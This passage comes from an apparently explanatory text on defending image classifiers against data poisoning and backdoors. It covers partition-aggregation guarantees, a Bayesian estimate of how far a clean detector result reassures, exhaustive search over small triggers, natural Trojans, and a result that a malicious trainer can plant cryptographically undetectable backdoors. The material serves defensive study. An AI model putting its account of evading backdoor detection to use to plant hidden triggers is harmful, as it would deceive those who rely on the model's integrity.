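Digits are easy enough to classify that weak models are still accurate when their votes are combined. On photographs, the vote was right only 70% of the time, and the guarantee covered nine changes in 50,000 images. Adding more models made both figures worse, because each model became so much less accurate that the votes were spread over too many classes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each sample to train several models, assigned in a structured way.

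The defense loses much less accuracy if the owner trusts the images and doubts only the labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.0% accurate and withstood 392 label flips for half of the test images.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that partition aggregation also defends against backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't work on models trained without poison. The number of poison samples still has to be small. Even at a rate of 0.001, the script's backdoor alters eight existing images, one more than the 60-to-30 vote is guaranteed to withstand.

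### When a detector finds nothing

A clean result from a detector means that its search failed to find a backdoor. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to find one. Let $p$ be the share of downloaded models that have a backdoor, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $a$ its false-alarm rate. The chance that a model has a backdoor although the detector found nothing is

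$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-a)}.$$

With $p=1\%$, $s=90\%$ and $a=10\%$, a clean result lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%. But researchers measure $s$ on attacks they already know. If the detector flags models with the attacker's chosen trigger only as often as clean models, $s$ is also 10% and the risk stays at 1%.

A defender can completely rule out a narrow family of triggers by trying every one on a sample of test images. For example, a 3-by-3 square of black and white pixels has 512 possible patterns and 676 possible positions on an MNIST image. That makes about 346,000 combinations, which a computer can test. This search doesn't cover faint patterns over the whole image, which have far too many versions to try.

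Detecting a Trojan in a model doesn't prove that anyone poisoned its training data. Reese and colleagues found that models trained on unpoisoned data can develop "natural Trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. These weaknesses are still worth fixing because an attacker can exploit them.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) uses cryptography to show that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect. The trainer controls how the model is made and can build a cryptographic lock into it. The result rules out a practical test that could certify any model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. It doesn't show that ordinary data poisoning is undetectable, because someone who only contributes poison samples to an honest training run lacks the trainer's control.
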